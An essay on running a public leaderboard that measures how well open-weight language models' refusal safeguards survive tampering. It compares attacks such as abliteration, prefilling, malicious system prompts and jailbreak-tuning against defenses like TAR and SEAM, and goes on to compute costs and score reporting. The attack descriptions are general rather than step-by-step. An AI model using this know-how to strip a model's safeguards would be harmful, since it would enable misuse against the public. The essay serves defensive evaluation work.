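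The threat model defines what the attacker can do and what the safeguard is supposed to prevent. *TamperBench* gives the attacker full access to the weights and internal representations, and it tests safeguards that work by refusal. An attack that teaches a model new facts about weapons would fall outside this threat model, because refusal training was never meant to stop it. Croce and colleagues cite a critique that DEEPSEC, an earlier benchmark for image classifiers, tested classifiers against kinds of change they weren't trained to resist and made some of the changes far too large. A low score on such a test is weak evidence that a defense failed to do its job.

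The maintainers need the code to run the attack. Held-out attacks and unusually dangerous ones can go into escrow, where a trusted third party holds the code and lets only the maintainers and an outside tester use it. The declared search space shows which settings the attacker could try. *TamperBench* lists learning rates from one millionth to one thousandth, six run lengths from 16 to 1,024 steps, three prompt formats and a few other choices. If an author instead picks settings by hand for each model, nobody can tell how much of a high score comes from the attack and how much from the author's effort in tuning it.

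*TamperBench* acknowledges that a successful attack doesn't always have to preserve utility, and describes the utility constraint as a safeguard against overfitting to the safety metric. The constraint is also needed to score some defenses fairly. A "self-destructive" defense, for example, allows harmful fine-tuning but makes it ruin the model. Without the constraint, the defense would be scored as a failure if the ruined model complied with everything, even though it had worked as designed.

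One utility test can miss some of the damage from tampering. In the 28 cases where tampering cut MMLU-Pro accuracy by at least 10%, scores on tests of instruction following, conversation, mathematics and coding also fell by at least 10% between 79% and 89% of the time, depending on the test. But changes on LAB-Bench, a test of biology research skills, were unrelated to changes on MMLU-Pro. If an attack's author claims that the attack unlocks help with biological weapons, the tampered model should also have to keep its biology score.

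Judges make mistakes, and a search that keeps the highest-scoring trial tends to pick trials that benefit from those mistakes. In the *TamperBench* data, changes in StrongREJECT scores had a rank correlation of 0.71 with changes on another harmfulness test, JailbreakBench, and only 0.54 with a third, Policy-Eval. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the two tests ordered the changes identically.) So the maintainers should score the winning model with a second judge not used in the search, and somebody should read a sample of the answers. The sample can be small, because if 30% of the answers are nonsense that the judge counted as harmful, ten random answers will include at least one of them 97% of the time.

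An outsider who reproduces the result with fresh seeds and a separate installation would have a fair chance of catching a different kind of error, such as the faults in TAR's original evaluation.

The reference panel is a fixed set of models on which the maintainers try out every candidate. Let $P$ be the panel, $W_S(m)$ the current worst-case score of model $m$, and $h_b(m)$ the score that the new attack $b$ reaches. The attack passes if

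$$\max_{m\in P}\big(h_b(m)-W_S(m)\big)>\tau$$

for some margin $\tau$ above zero. The margin is needed because useless attacks would otherwise pass by luck. Suppose the suite has eight attacks with 40 trials each, and the candidate is exactly as good as each of them. On any one model, it has a one-in-nine chance of producing the highest score. On a panel of ten models, the chance that it raises at least one worst-case score is $1-(8/9)^{10}$, or about 69%. The maintainers should therefore repeat the winning trial on fresh prompts. They should also check that the candidate beats an equal number of extra trials of the old attacks.

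### Abliteration as a test case

*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) is a good test case for these criteria. It tests two attacks that involve no training. Abliteration edits the weights directly, and in prefilling the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer. The paper applies both to copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct defended with TAR and with SEAM, a self-destructive defense.

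There are many possible abliteration edits, and some work much better than others. Kuo and colleagues tried 96 on each model, and also measured what an attacker would achieve with fewer. They chose these smaller sets either at random or by success on a separate validation set of prompts. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests from the BeaverTails benchmark that succeeded:

| Edits tried | SEAM | TAR |
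|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 5 |
| 1, random | 4 | 5 |
| 5, random | 16 | 12 |
| 20, random | 39 | 19 |
| 1, chosen on validation data | 58 | 6 |
| 20, chosen on validation data | 72 | 21 |
| All 96 | 73 | 26 |

SEAM looks slightly safer than TAR before the attack. After the full search, it looks much worse than TAR and not far from the undefended model, which goes from 13% to 85%. A single random edit doesn't change the original order, so a leaderboard that ran abliteration once at an arbitrary setting would still have ranked SEAM first. One well-chosen edit is enough to expose most of SEAM's weakness but almost none of TAR's. An attack's definition therefore has to include its search budget.

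SEAM's failure makes sense, because only harmful fine-tuning sets off its self-destruction, and abliteration involves no training.

The full-search figures can't go straight into a table of worst-case scores, however, because Kuo and colleagues counted a request as successful if any of the 96 edited models complied. *TamperBench* selects one tampered model and scores it on every prompt. If $s_i(t)$ is 1 when edit $t$ succeeds on prompt $i$ and 0 otherwise, then

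$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_t s_i(t)\ \ge\ \max_t\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i(t).$$

The left side is the success rate in the last row of the table, and the right side is the kind of number a leaderboard would normally show. An attacker could keep 96 copies and ask them all each question, but would then have to recognize which answers were good. The 58% and 6% figures are better for comparing this attack with others.

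Counting this way also magnifies the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of harmless answers, and its errors were independent, 62% of the prompts would look broken after 96 attempts even if no edit had worked. The true error rate must be lower, since TAR stayed at 26%, but a rate of about 0.3% would produce nearly all of that 26%. The errors are probably not independent, because similar answers to the same prompt tend to fool a judge together, and this would make the effect smaller. A useful control would be to give each model 96 neutral edits of the same size and count the prompts the judge flags.

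In a later experiment, Kuo and colleagues used a different judge and a different set of BeaverTails prompts. Abliteration succeeded on 98% of requests with SEAM and 83% with TAR. TAR still did better, but by 15 points instead of 47, and hardly anyone would call it resistant when the attack succeeds on 83% of requests. Since the judge and the prompts changed together, the two experiments don't show which was responsible.

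Whether an attack stays within a utility limit depends on the test. Kuo and colleagues measured general ability after one pre-selected edit. On MMLU, SEAM dropped from 63.0% to 61.5% and TAR rose from 47.4% to 48.4%, so both would easily pass a 10% limit. But on Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, the edit lowered TAR's score for matching reference answers from 28.9 to 21.6, a loss of about a quarter. A leaderboard that applied the same limit to Alpaca scores would reject that edit.

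The TAR figures on the other two benchmarks need checking before use. In the main results table, the full search succeeds 62% of the time on AdvBench and 33% on HarmBench. The table on search budgets gives 68% and 77% for what its caption describes as the same search. In that second table, five random edits are enough to reach 52% on HarmBench, so the two tables can't come from the same run. SEAM's figures for the 8B model agree across the two tables, and SEAM does worse than TAR whichever TAR figures are right. For the 1B Llama model with SEAM, however, three tables give different success rates on BeaverTails of 38%, 43% and 23%. The comparison above uses the BeaverTails figures for the 8B models, which are the same in both tables.

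The paper also adds to the confusion over what "TAR" means. Kuo and colleagues trained their own defended models, and their version of TAR simulated between 4 and 16 attack steps, compared with 64 in the original method. Their results are for those models, not the checkpoint that TAR's developers released.

Abliteration still looks like a strong candidate. It is within the threat model, and outsiders such as Tech Against Terrorism have used it successfully on other models, but it has not yet been through the panel test. Under the second judge, abliteration beat fine-tuning on both defenses (98% to 73% on SEAM and 83% to 50% on TAR), but the fine-tuning followed one fixed recipe with only 10% harmful examples. A full fine-tuning sweep using only harmful data might have matched or beaten abliteration.

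The omission of abliteration already matters for one entry in *TamperBench*. ReFAT, one of the five defended copies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, was trained against a simulated removal of the model's refusal pattern, which is what abliteration does. ReFAT failed against the attacks it faced in the KDD study, but none of the study's nine attacks is abliteration, so the results can't show whether ReFAT resists it.

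### Attacks that leave the weights alone

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (ICML 2026) makes the case for a wider suite of attacks, since people who run a model on their own hardware may not need to change its weights. The study tested three models: Qwen3.5-9B, a 1.7-billion-parameter model with safety built into its initial training, and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with a self-destructive safeguard. The attacks included suppressing refusal in the models' representations and combining a malicious system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before the conversation) with prefilling. Harmful responses increased substantially.

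Attacks on internal representations belong in a tampering suite. An attacker can cancel the same refusal pattern permanently in the weights, as Kuo and colleagues did, or temporarily while the model runs. A rule that admitted only changes to the weights would reject the temporary version, even though it gives the attacker much the same model. The rule would also exclude *TamperBench*'s own embedding attack.

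Prefilling and system prompts are a harder case. On the 8B models, prefilling alone did little, raising success on BeaverTails from 2% to 6% for SEAM and from 5% to 9% for TAR. On a small Qwen model with SEAM, it did much more. Success went from 1% to 34% with prefilling, 16% with abliteration and 63% with both. On the 3B Llama model with SEAM, the two attacks reached 20% and 41% separately and 80% together. A suite without prefilling would therefore make some defenses look far better than they are. (These results also show why the reference panel needs several model families and sizes. On a panel of 8B Llama models, prefilling would have looked barely worth including.)

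The argument against admitting prompt attacks is that they don't test whether safeguards survive tampering. If prefilling works on a model before anyone has changed its weights, its safeguards were already weak, and a jailbreak leaderboard could have shown that. The leaderboard can address both concerns by letting tampering attacks use any prompt and reporting prompt-only results in a separate column. Tampering attacks should be allowed any prompt because an attacker with the weights controls the whole conversation. The separate column would let readers see whether a poor score needed tampering. This approach also fits the paper's recommendation to test at the level of prompts, representations and weights.

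The leaderboard should include abliteration in the worst-case scores of TAR and SEAM, even though their developers only promised resistance to fine-tuning. They might object that this repeats DEEPSEC's mistake, but abliteration is no harder to carry out than fine-tuning, and anyone with the weights can use it. The leaderboard should also show results for each attack, so that a defense that does well against fine-tuning gets credit for it.

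### When a new setting counts as a new attack

The line between a new attack and an old one can be blurred. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) added a fixed framing, such as a jailbreak prompt, to the examples used in ordinary harmful fine-tuning. This could be called a new attack or just fine-tuning with different data.

There is good evidence that the attack was new for closed models, where attackers usually have to hide their harmful examples. Plain harmful fine-tuning gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a StrongREJECT score of about 0.35, and adding an innocent-looking style instruction raised it to 0.7 or more. Using a jailbreak prompt only after plain harmful fine-tuning produced just part of the effect. The strongest variant is called "competing objectives" because its framing sets the model's helpfulness against its safety training. With 95% confidence, it was the most effective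 attack on GPT-4o, among the top two on Claude 3 Haiku and in the top three on Gemini 1.5 Flash.

But the share of harmful examples, an ordinary setting that would not normally be called a new attack, mattered about as much as the framing. When Murphy and colleagues raised it from 2% to 100%, harmfulness rose by around 50 percentage points on Gemini 1.5 Flash and by 10 to 20 on Gemini 2.0 Flash. They also varied the harmful share, the learning rate and the length of training on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. When all three were very low or very high, every method ended up about equally harmful. The competing-objectives prompts stood out only at settings between those extremes.

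An attacker with the weights can choose the high end, so the framing should matter less on a tampering leaderboard. The KDD study used only harmful examples, and its averages fit this:

| Attack | Mean harmfulness over 21 models |
|---|---|
| Competing objectives | 0.84 |
| Plain fine-tuning, all parameters | 0.82 |
| Plain fine-tuning, LoRA | 0.81 |
| Backdoor (a fixed trigger phrase) | 0.79 |
| Style modulation | 0.76 |

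Competing objectives was the strongest attack on 14 of the 21 models, so it should be admitted. The other two types of jailbreak-tuning were weaker on average than plain fine-tuning, but they may still set the worst-case score for some model, which the panel test would check.

A workable rule would start from the declared search space. If a proposed setting lies inside that space, the attack isn't new, and running it only adds more trials. If the setting exceeds a limit, for example by using ten times as many harmful examples, the question is whether to change the limit. Any change should apply to every attack of that type and wait for the next release. A proposal counts as a new attack when it does something that no setting in the current space can do, such as editing weights without training, and when it outperforms the same number of extra trials of the closest existing attack.

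Without a rule like this, the suite could fill up with near-copies. Murphy and colleagues found that jailbreak prompts which worked better on their own tended to work better in jailbreak-tuning, although they caution that they had few data points. Every new jailbreak prompt could therefore be turned into another variant. Three of the nine attacks in *TamperBench* come from this family. That does little harm to a worst-case score, but an average counts the family three times. The maintainers could instead treat jailbreak-tuning as one attack and make the framing one of the settings that the search chooses.

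### Conflicts of interest

The people best qualified to apply these criteria often have a stake in the result. Under RobustBench's rule, Croce and Hein would help decide whether someone else's attack should replace their own. Tom Tseng and Kellin Pelrine of the *TamperBench* team also co-wrote *Jailbreak-Tuning*, which supplied the attack that *TamperBench* found most severe. Stephen Casper helped develop LAT, one of the five defenses tested on released checkpoints.

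A maintainer's stake in a defense is more worrying than a stake in an attack. An attack's author wants a high harmfulness score, but the other criteria are designed to check whether that score is real. A defense's developer has a reason to keep out an attack that breaks it, and readers never see the attacks that maintainers reject. Maintainers should therefore stay out of decisions on attacks that affect their own defenses, and they should publish a list of rejected attacks with the criterion each one failed.

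Some submitters have both kinds. Kuo and colleagues also propose a defense, ART, which trains a model to withstand abliteration. On a small Gemma model, it cut abliteration's success rate from 93% to 49%. On the 8B Llama model, ART alone left fine-tuning's success rate at about 77%. Adding abliteration to a suite would help ART relative to defenses built only against fine-tuning. This is no reason to reject abliteration, but someone other than Kuo and colleagues should run the panel test.

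### What to publish

A leaderboard that collects the strongest attacks also helps people who want to misuse models. Murphy and colleagues released their datasets and training scripts, which lets others check the work and build on it. They also found that as few as ten harmful examples can remove almost all refusals, so an attacker needs little help from a leaderboard to get started. Hosting code for attacks that are already public probably adds little risk.

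Tampered weights are different because anyone can download and use them without any skill or training hardware. Outsiders also don't need them to check a result, because they can make a close copy if they have the code, settings, original checkpoint and random seed. Maintainers should keep tampered weights offline for as long as they need them for re-scoring, then delete them. Saved answers to harmful prompts need similar care, since the best of them may contain the information that the safeguard was supposed to withhold.

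The best attack settings for each model are an intermediate case. An attacker who has them can skip the search, which matters little for a weak 1B model but could matter a lot for a very capable one. The maintainers could publish the search space and the scores, and give the best settings only to people who agree to reproduce the result.

Escrow with a fixed release date is a reasonable compromise for a powerful new attack, but the delay helps less than it does with ordinary software. A software company can use the time to send out a fix, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can't recall the copies already in circulation. The delay is most useful when the attack also works on models that developers haven't released yet.

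## Re-running old entries, and what it costs

After admitting a new attack, the maintainers have to run it on models that may have joined the leaderboard years earlier. For each entry, they should:

1. retrieve the exact checkpoint and confirm its hash, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes;
2. reproduce an old score, to check that the current software still gives the same result;
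3. run the new attack's full sweep;
4. discard the trials that violate the utility constraint;
5. keep the old worst-case score if it is higher than the best remaining trial;
6. archive the settings, random seeds, software versions and answers from every trial.

*TamperBench* can load a model by its repository name on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. The hash is necessary because the repository's owner can later replace the files without changing the name.

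Reproducing an old score takes little compute if the maintainers start with the easiest checks. They can first re-grade some stored answers, which should give identical scores if they run the judge themselves. They can then re-test the untouched model and repeat the winning trial of one old attack with its original seed. *TamperBench* can run an attack from saved settings, so this last check takes one trial instead of a sweep.

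Small differences between runs are normal. When Croce and colleagues extended RobustBench to ImageNet, different versions of two software libraries changed a model's ordinary accuracy by up to 0.16 percentage points, or eight images out of 5,000. They fixed the versions, though they didn't expect the ranking to depend on them. Fine-tuning is much less stable. Qi and colleagues found that changing the order of the training data could decide whether an attack on TAR worked. The maintainers therefore need to know how much a score varies between seeds before they can say that a repeat has failed to reproduce it. If it has failed, they can't compare the old maximum with the new attack's result and must re-run the old attacks too.

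### What needs a new attack and what doesn't

*TamperBench* divides each evaluation into three stages. In the first, inference, the tampered model answers the test prompts. In the second, a judge scores each answer. In the third, the software combines the scores into one number. Inference usually takes the most computing, so the software saves the answers. How much work a change creates depends on the earliest stage it affects:

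| Change | Work for each old entry |
|---|---|
| Different average or summary | Recalculate from the stored scores |
| Different utility limit | Select again from the stored trials |
| New judge | Grade the stored answers again |
| New harmful prompts or utility test | Generate new answers with the tampered models |
| Larger search budget | Run the extra trials |
| New attack | Run a full sweep |

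Scoring old entries on new prompts requires the tampered weights, which the maintainers may have deleted. They can recreate the winning model for each pairing of attack and entry, which takes 168 training runs for eight attacks and 21 entries. Recreating the best few models for each pairing would be safer, because the trial that came second on the old prompts might have won on the new ones.

Switching to a new judge requires no training runs if the maintainers kept the answers from all 40 trials, not just the winner. Re-scoring those answers still isn't quite equivalent to a new sweep. Optuna used the old judge's scores to choose which settings to try next, and with the new judge it might have found a more damaging attack. Later entries get a sweep guided by the new judge, so they face a slightly stronger attacker than the old entries did. A few extra trials for each old entry would reduce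 this difference.

Stored answers can also expose mistakes in the utility test. The program that grades MMLU-Pro looks for the letter of the chosen option. The released TAR checkpoint gave no letter in 22% of its answers, and instead wrote out one of the options. When the *TamperBench* team had a language model grade the answers, the checkpoint's accuracy rose from 18% to 24%. (Elsewhere the two graders agreed 98.4% of the time, and the choice made no real difference.)

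That correction could change which attacks count. Suppose fine-tuning teaches the TAR checkpoint to answer with letters but lowers its real accuracy from 24% to 17%. The letter-based grader would measure a fall from 18% to 17%, which is well within the 10% limit. The better grader would measure a loss of more than a quarter, so the trial should fail. With the stored answers, the maintainers could find and fix this error without training anything.

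### Entries that nobody can re-run

Some entries have no checkpoint to retrieve. Croce and colleagues require new entries to come with a public paper and a checkpoint, which the developers may share privately. They also accept temporary, unverified entries if the developers have run AutoAttack themselves, but reserve the right to remove these entries if no checkpoint arrives. Accepting them keeps the table up to date, but if a better attack comes out before the checkpoint is shared, only the developers can run it on those models.

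Outsiders have access to fewer models than the maintainers do. In 2021 RobustBench's public collection contained 39 of the 63 models on its main CIFAR-10 leaderboard, so an outsider could not have repeated the whole ranking from it. The maintainers may have held private copies of some of the others, since they publish a model only with its developers' permission.

A tampering leaderboard has less reason to accept temporary entries, because its entries are supposed to be open-weight models. Its maintainers could refuse to list a model until they have the weights. They should then store their own copy, because the owner may delete the repository. They should also store the software used to run the model, since a future version may not load it.

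If a checkpoint is lost, the maintainers shouldn't estimate its new score from the other entries. In the experiment by Kuo and colleagues, the full search for abliteration raised the success rate by 71 percentage points on SEAM and by 21 on TAR, so using one model's increase to estimate the other's would have given an error of 50 points. Retraining the defense from published code produces a different model, which belongs in the table as a new entry.

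### From trials to GPU-hours

Sweeping eight attacks on 21 models, with 40 trials for each attack on each model, takes 6,720 trials. A new attack with 40 trials per model adds 840. *TamperBench* doesn't report how much computing its trials took, but its settings give a rough upper bound.

The longest training run in the search has 1,024 steps. With 16 examples in each step and at most 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) in each example, the model processes at most about 34 million tokens. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, two to compute the model's output and four to work out how to change the weights. If $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of tokens and $F$ the number of operations that one graphics processor (GPU) performs in a second, then

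$$\text{GPU-hours}=\frac{6ND}{3600\,F}.$$

We assume that a modern data-center GPU sustains 400 trillion operations per second and rents for $2.50 an hour. Real figures could easily differ by a factor of two. One trial on an 8-billion-parameter model takes $1.6\times10^{18}$ operations, or 1.1 GPU-hours at that speed.

Each trial also needs an evaluation. Assume that about 300 harmful prompts and the 560 MMLU-Pro questions come to 1.2 million tokens, including the answers. Running a model takes only two operations per parameter per token, but generating text uses a GPU inefficiently, so assume a tenth of the training speed. An evaluation then takes about 8 minutes on one GPU for an 8B model. The estimates in GPU-hours are:

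| | 8B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| Training, one trial | 1.1 | 9.8 |
| Training, one sweep of 40 trials | 45 | 390 |
| Evaluation, one sweep | 5 | 47 |
| Eight sweeps with evaluation | 400 | 3,500 |

For comparison, AutoAttack took at most 15 hours on one older GPU for each of the four classifiers that Croce and colleagues timed.

The 21 models in the KDD study have about 107 billion parameters in total. Running one new attack on all of them would take about 670 GPU-hours and cost about $1,700. Re-running all eight swept attacks would take about 5,300 GPU-hours and cost about $13,000. A server with eight GPUs would need three and a half days for the first job and four weeks for the second.

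The training figures are probably too high. The average run would be 333 steps instead of 1,024 if the search chose evenly among the six permitted lengths, and most questions and answers are much shorter than 2,048 tokens. The settings also list a single pass through the 1,350 training examples, which would take 85 steps. Hugging Face's training software ignores that limit by default when the user sets a number of steps, but if the limit did apply, the longest run would be about a twelfth as long.

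Other details raise the estimate. The batch size of 16 is per GPU, so a run on several GPUs could process more examples per step. *TamperBench* also saves memory by recomputing some intermediate results, which raises the six operations to about eight when an attack updates every parameter. LoRA skips part of the work and stays near six. Five of the eight swept attacks use LoRA, so the average is about 6.75, and assuming six adds only a small error compared with the others.

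The embedding attack adds little computing because the team ran it only once on each model. Each run takes seven to eight times as much computing as a fine-tuning trial, so the 21 runs equal about 150 to 170 fine-tuning trials, or roughly 2% of the total. A sweep of 40 trials would have equaled 280 to 320 fine-tuning trials on each model, nearly doubling the computing for the whole study. Running the attack once is a sensible saving, but its score then depends on how well one fixed setting suits each model.

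### Models too large for one machine

The team ran only one or two attacks, with 30 trials each, on its 32- and 70-billion-parameter models, for a total of 30 to 60 trials per model instead of 320.

Some open-weight models now have about a trillion parameters, but many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, which reduces the computation. If a model used 40 billion per token, one trial would take about 5.6 GPU-hours by the same rule, less than for a 70B model that uses all its parameters.

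Memory is a harder limit because all the parameters have to be available. At two bytes each, a trillion parameters take up 2,000 gigabytes, which would fill 25 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each. Updating every parameter with a standard optimizer often takes about 16 bytes per parameter, so that would need 200 GPUs. Suppose that each trial occupies them for an hour, including the time to load and save the model. One sweep would then use 8,000 GPU-hours and cost $20,000, although the arithmetic accounts for only about 220 of those hours. LoRA might fit on 32 GPUs, which would bring the sweep down to about $3,200. (The figures for these models are guesses at the scale, and compressed weights would reduce them.)

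The obvious way to save compute is to use only LoRA on the largest models. In the first version of *TamperBench*, LoRA did at least as well as full fine-tuning on 14 of the 21 models, with similar or better utility, so the attacks would probably be only slightly weaker on average. But a defense that happened to resist LoRA but not full fine-tuning would get too high a score, and only the largest models could benefit from this.

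Storage also costs more for language models than for image models. RobustBench's public collection took up about 24 gigabytes in 2021, which fit within a $2-a-month storage plan. The 21 untouched language models would need over 200 gigabytes, not counting any tampered copies.

### Cheaper re-runs and their errors

Maintainers can skip the most trials when a new attack turns out to be useless. Trying it first on a panel of five models takes 200 trials, and if no score rises, they can skip the other 640. But they could miss an attack that works on only one entry, since a random panel of five would include that entry just 24% of the time. Choosing one model for each kind of defense improves the odds, though a new kind of defense won't be represented. Running ten trials on each of the other 16 entries would take another 160 trials and catch any attack that works under most settings.

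Maintainers can shorten a search by starting from settings that worked on similar models. For example, if full fine-tuning worked best on one Llama model at a certain learning rate, a search on the next Llama model could start there and perhaps need only ten trials. This works badly for an unusual defense, because those settings don't suit it and ten trials may be too few to find better ones. The defense would then look strong because it was unfamiliar. Later entries would also look worse than earlier ones, because the maintainers find better attack settings as they gain experience, and this error grows over time. They can avoid it by also trying each new best setting on the older models.

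Maintainers could save compute by stopping weak trials early. For an 8B model, testing each trial after 256 of 1,024 steps and abandoning the worse half would save about 17 GPU-hours of training per sweep, but the extra evaluations would use 5 GPU-hours. The bigger problem is that some defenses are built to delay an attack. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* reports that, in a repeated test, TAR's safeguard became unreliable only after 500 steps. A check at 256 steps would therefore abandon many of the trials that were about to succeed. It is safer to stop trials in which the model's general ability has already collapsed, because those are unlikely to pass the utility constraint later.

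**Re-running only the top ranks.** This sounds careless, but it can give an exact answer. A new attack can't lower a worst-case score if the rest of the test stays the same, so an entry's old score is the best it can hope for. The maintainers can work down from the top and stop when enough of the new scores are better than the old score of the next entry. Take five entries and suppose that only the top three matter:

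| Entry | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| B | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| D | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| E | 0.80 | not run |

B, C and D are now the top three, because E and every entry below it must score at least 0.80. The shortcut saves little when scores are as close together as those in the KDD study, and it doesn't reliably rank the entries further down. It also fails for an average score, because a weak new attack can lower the average.

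AutoAttack saves computation by running each attack only on the images that earlier attacks didn't break. A tampering leaderboard could do something similar by declaring a model broken above a harmfulness of, say, 0.70 and no longer attacking it. All 21 models in the KDD study are already above that threshold, so a new attack would require no re-runs. However, the leaderboard would no longer rank broken models, which are currently all of its entries.

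### Predicting results instead of running them

A more ambitious approach is to test models on a small part of the benchmark and predict the rest of their results. Prabhu, Udandarao and colleagues (2024) did this for image classifiers in *Efficient Lifelong Model Evaluation in an Era of Rapid Progress*. They built two collections of 1.69 and 1.98 million test images, and their method, Sort & Search, uses stored results from earlier models to avoid testing new models on every image.

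The method sorts the images from easiest to hardest by how many earlier models classified them correctly, then tests a new model on a small number of images spaced evenly along that order. It predicts that the model gets every image before a cutoff right and every image after it wrong. To find the cutoff, it adds one for each correct answer, subtracts one for each mistake, and takes the point where the running total is highest. If seven test images give right, right, wrong, right, right, wrong, wrong, the total peaks at the fifth, so the method would predict success on about the easiest 71% of the collection.

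With around 2,000 test images per model, Prabhu and colleagues' method cut the computing from 180 GPU-days to 5 GPU-hours. Its predictions for individual images were wrong 15% to 17% of the time with 100 test images. The researchers count errors image by image because a method can predict a model's total score perfectly while getting every image wrong.

They also separated two sources of error. The error from testing too few images almost disappeared after 100 to 1,000 images. Nearly all the remaining error came from assuming that the same images are hard for every model, and testing more images can't reduce it. The assumption is reasonable for these classifiers, since the results of all 167 ImageNet models were positively correlated.

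The same method also works for new images. It sorts the models by accuracy, tests each new image on a few of them and predicts the results for the rest. When each image was tested on 64 of 31,250 models, fewer than 15% of the predictions were wrong. Maintainers of a tampering leaderboard might hope to sort their entries by resistance, run each new attack on a few and predict the results for the rest.

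The method probably wouldn't work here, because defenses fail in different ways. SEAM looked slightly safer than TAR before abliteration and far worse afterwards, so no single order could have predicted both results. Twenty-one entries are also very few to learn an order from. Sorting the ImageNet images with ten models instead of 50 raised the error by about two percentage points. Above all, a worst-case score often depends on one surprising result, the kind this method is least able to predict. Prabhu and colleagues expect the method to extend to language models, but they tested it only on image classifiers.

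Sort & Search might be more useful inside a sweep. The tampered models from thousands of trials have all answered the same harmful prompts, so the maintainers could test each new trial on a few well-chosen prompts and give only the best trials the full test. By the estimates above, however, evaluation accounts for only about a tenth of a sweep's cost when training runs are long, so even a thousandfold saving on evaluation would cut the total by only about a tenth.

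### Why equal money is not an equal test

Spending the same number of GPU-hours on every entry would tend to make larger models look safer. 400 GPU-hours is enough for 320 trials on an 8B model but only about 37 on a 70B model, or fewer than five for each attack. A worst-case score is a maximum over trials, and it tends to be lower when there are fewer of them.

As a rough illustration, suppose one setting in twenty removes a model's safeguards and the search picks settings at random. The chance of finding at least one such setting is 87% with 40 trials, 79% with 30 and 23% with five. Optuna should do better than random search, but it needs some trials to learn from.

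In *TamperBench*, Llama-3-70B-Instruct still reached 0.93 with the smaller search budget. A high score shows that a model is breakable even when the search is small, but a low score would have been hard to interpret. The maintainers should therefore use the same number of trials for every model, and leave the largest models out of the main ranking if running that many trials on them is too expensive.

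### Who pays

The organizers of academic benchmarks usually arrange their own computing. Croce and colleagues run RobustBench's evaluations on their research groups' servers, which they count as no extra cost. The *TamperBench* team used a cluster owned by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. This works well for a single study, but a leaderboard needs computing every year, and a donor who supported the first release is not obliged to support later ones.

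Entrants could pay for their own first evaluation. By the estimates above, that would be at most about $1,000 for an 8B model, which most research groups could afford, and nearly $9,000 for a 70B model, which many couldn't. It is harder to get them to pay for re-runs, because the researchers who built a defense may have moved on by the time a new attack comes out, and they gain nothing from a test that can only make their score worse. If entrants run the attacks themselves, they also have a reason to search less thoroughly.

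Attack authors have the opposite incentive, since they want their attack to succeed. If an author claims that an attack takes a model to 0.85, the maintainers can check this by repeating the winning trial once, whereas checking a claim that a model resists an attack takes the whole sweep. For a new attack on 21 models, the author could run all 840 trials and the maintainers could repeat the 21 winners, which is 2.5% of the work. The author would have to use the same budget on every entry, or they might spend most of their effort on a rival's defense. Maintainers could check this from the logs, and they could pay for the runs when an author has a good attack but no money.

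I think the fairest arrangement is for entrants to pay for their first evaluation, with help for small groups, and for attack authors to pay for the panel test. The organizers should raise money for the full re-runs before they promise a release. With three new attacks a year, the re-runs for the 21 small models would cost about $5,000, probably less than the staff time to supervise them. Ten 70B models would add about $33,000.

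For trillion-parameter models, the developer may be the only party with enough hardware ready. The maintainers could use that hardware if they choose the settings and seeds, run the code themselves, and take the answers away for grading.

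## How to report scores and ranks that change

After the re-runs, the maintainers have new scores for models that readers know by their old scores. The following example uses invented harmfulness scores to show how this can confuse readers. Release 1 has attacks 1 and 2, and release 2 adds attack 3.

| Model | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Worst case, release 1 | Worst case, release 2 | Average, release 1 | Average, release 2 |
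|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.560 | 0.657 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.625 | 0.617 |
| C | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.620 | 0.640 |
| D | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.770 | 0.767 |

The order by worst-case score, with the safest model first, changes from A, C, B, D to C, B, D, A. The order by average score changes from A, C, B, D to B, C, A, D. The averages of B and D fall because attack 3 is weak against them, but neither model became safer.

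Kendall's tau measures how far two orderings agree. It looks at every pair of entries and compares the number of pairs in the same order both times with the number that swapped:

$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs in the same order}-\text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

A tau of 1 means the orders are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. In the worst-case ranking, A's order relative to each of the other three models reverses, and the remaining three pairs keep their order, so tau is 0.

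A reader who saw only the tau of 0 might think attack 3 had shuffled the whole table, when one model fell and the others kept their order. The average ranking also has a tau of 0, but there B overtakes C as well. Tau also depends on the length of the table. If one of 21 entries fell from first place to last, 20 of the 210 pairs would change order, and tau would be 0.81. The maintainers should therefore name the entries that moved most and give tau only as a supplement.

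### What a changelog should separate

An entry's score or rank can change for five reasons, and the reason affects what the change means. A higher score after a new attack or a larger search budget reveals a weakness the model already had. A new metric or judge changes the scale. A bug fix means the old score was wrong. New entries change the ranks of old ones but not their scores.

Release 2 is easy to explain because it makes only one change. Suppose that release 3 makes the other four. The maintainers can apply them one at a time and work out the worst-case scores after each step (these figures are also invented):

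| Step | A | B | C | D | E | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release 2 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.80 | | C, B, D, A |
| Fix a bug that counted some refusals as harmful | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.80 | | B, C, D, A |
| Double the search to 80 trials | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.80 | | B, C, D, A |
| Replace the judge | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.75 | | C, B, D, A |
| Add model E | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.60 | E, C, B, D, A |

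A reader who compares only the first and last rows will see A improve from 0.85 to 0.78. The steps in between show that the larger search made A look slightly worse and that the whole improvement came from the new judge. C is ahead of B in both releases, but B was ahead after the bug fix, so C's lead depends on the choice of judge.

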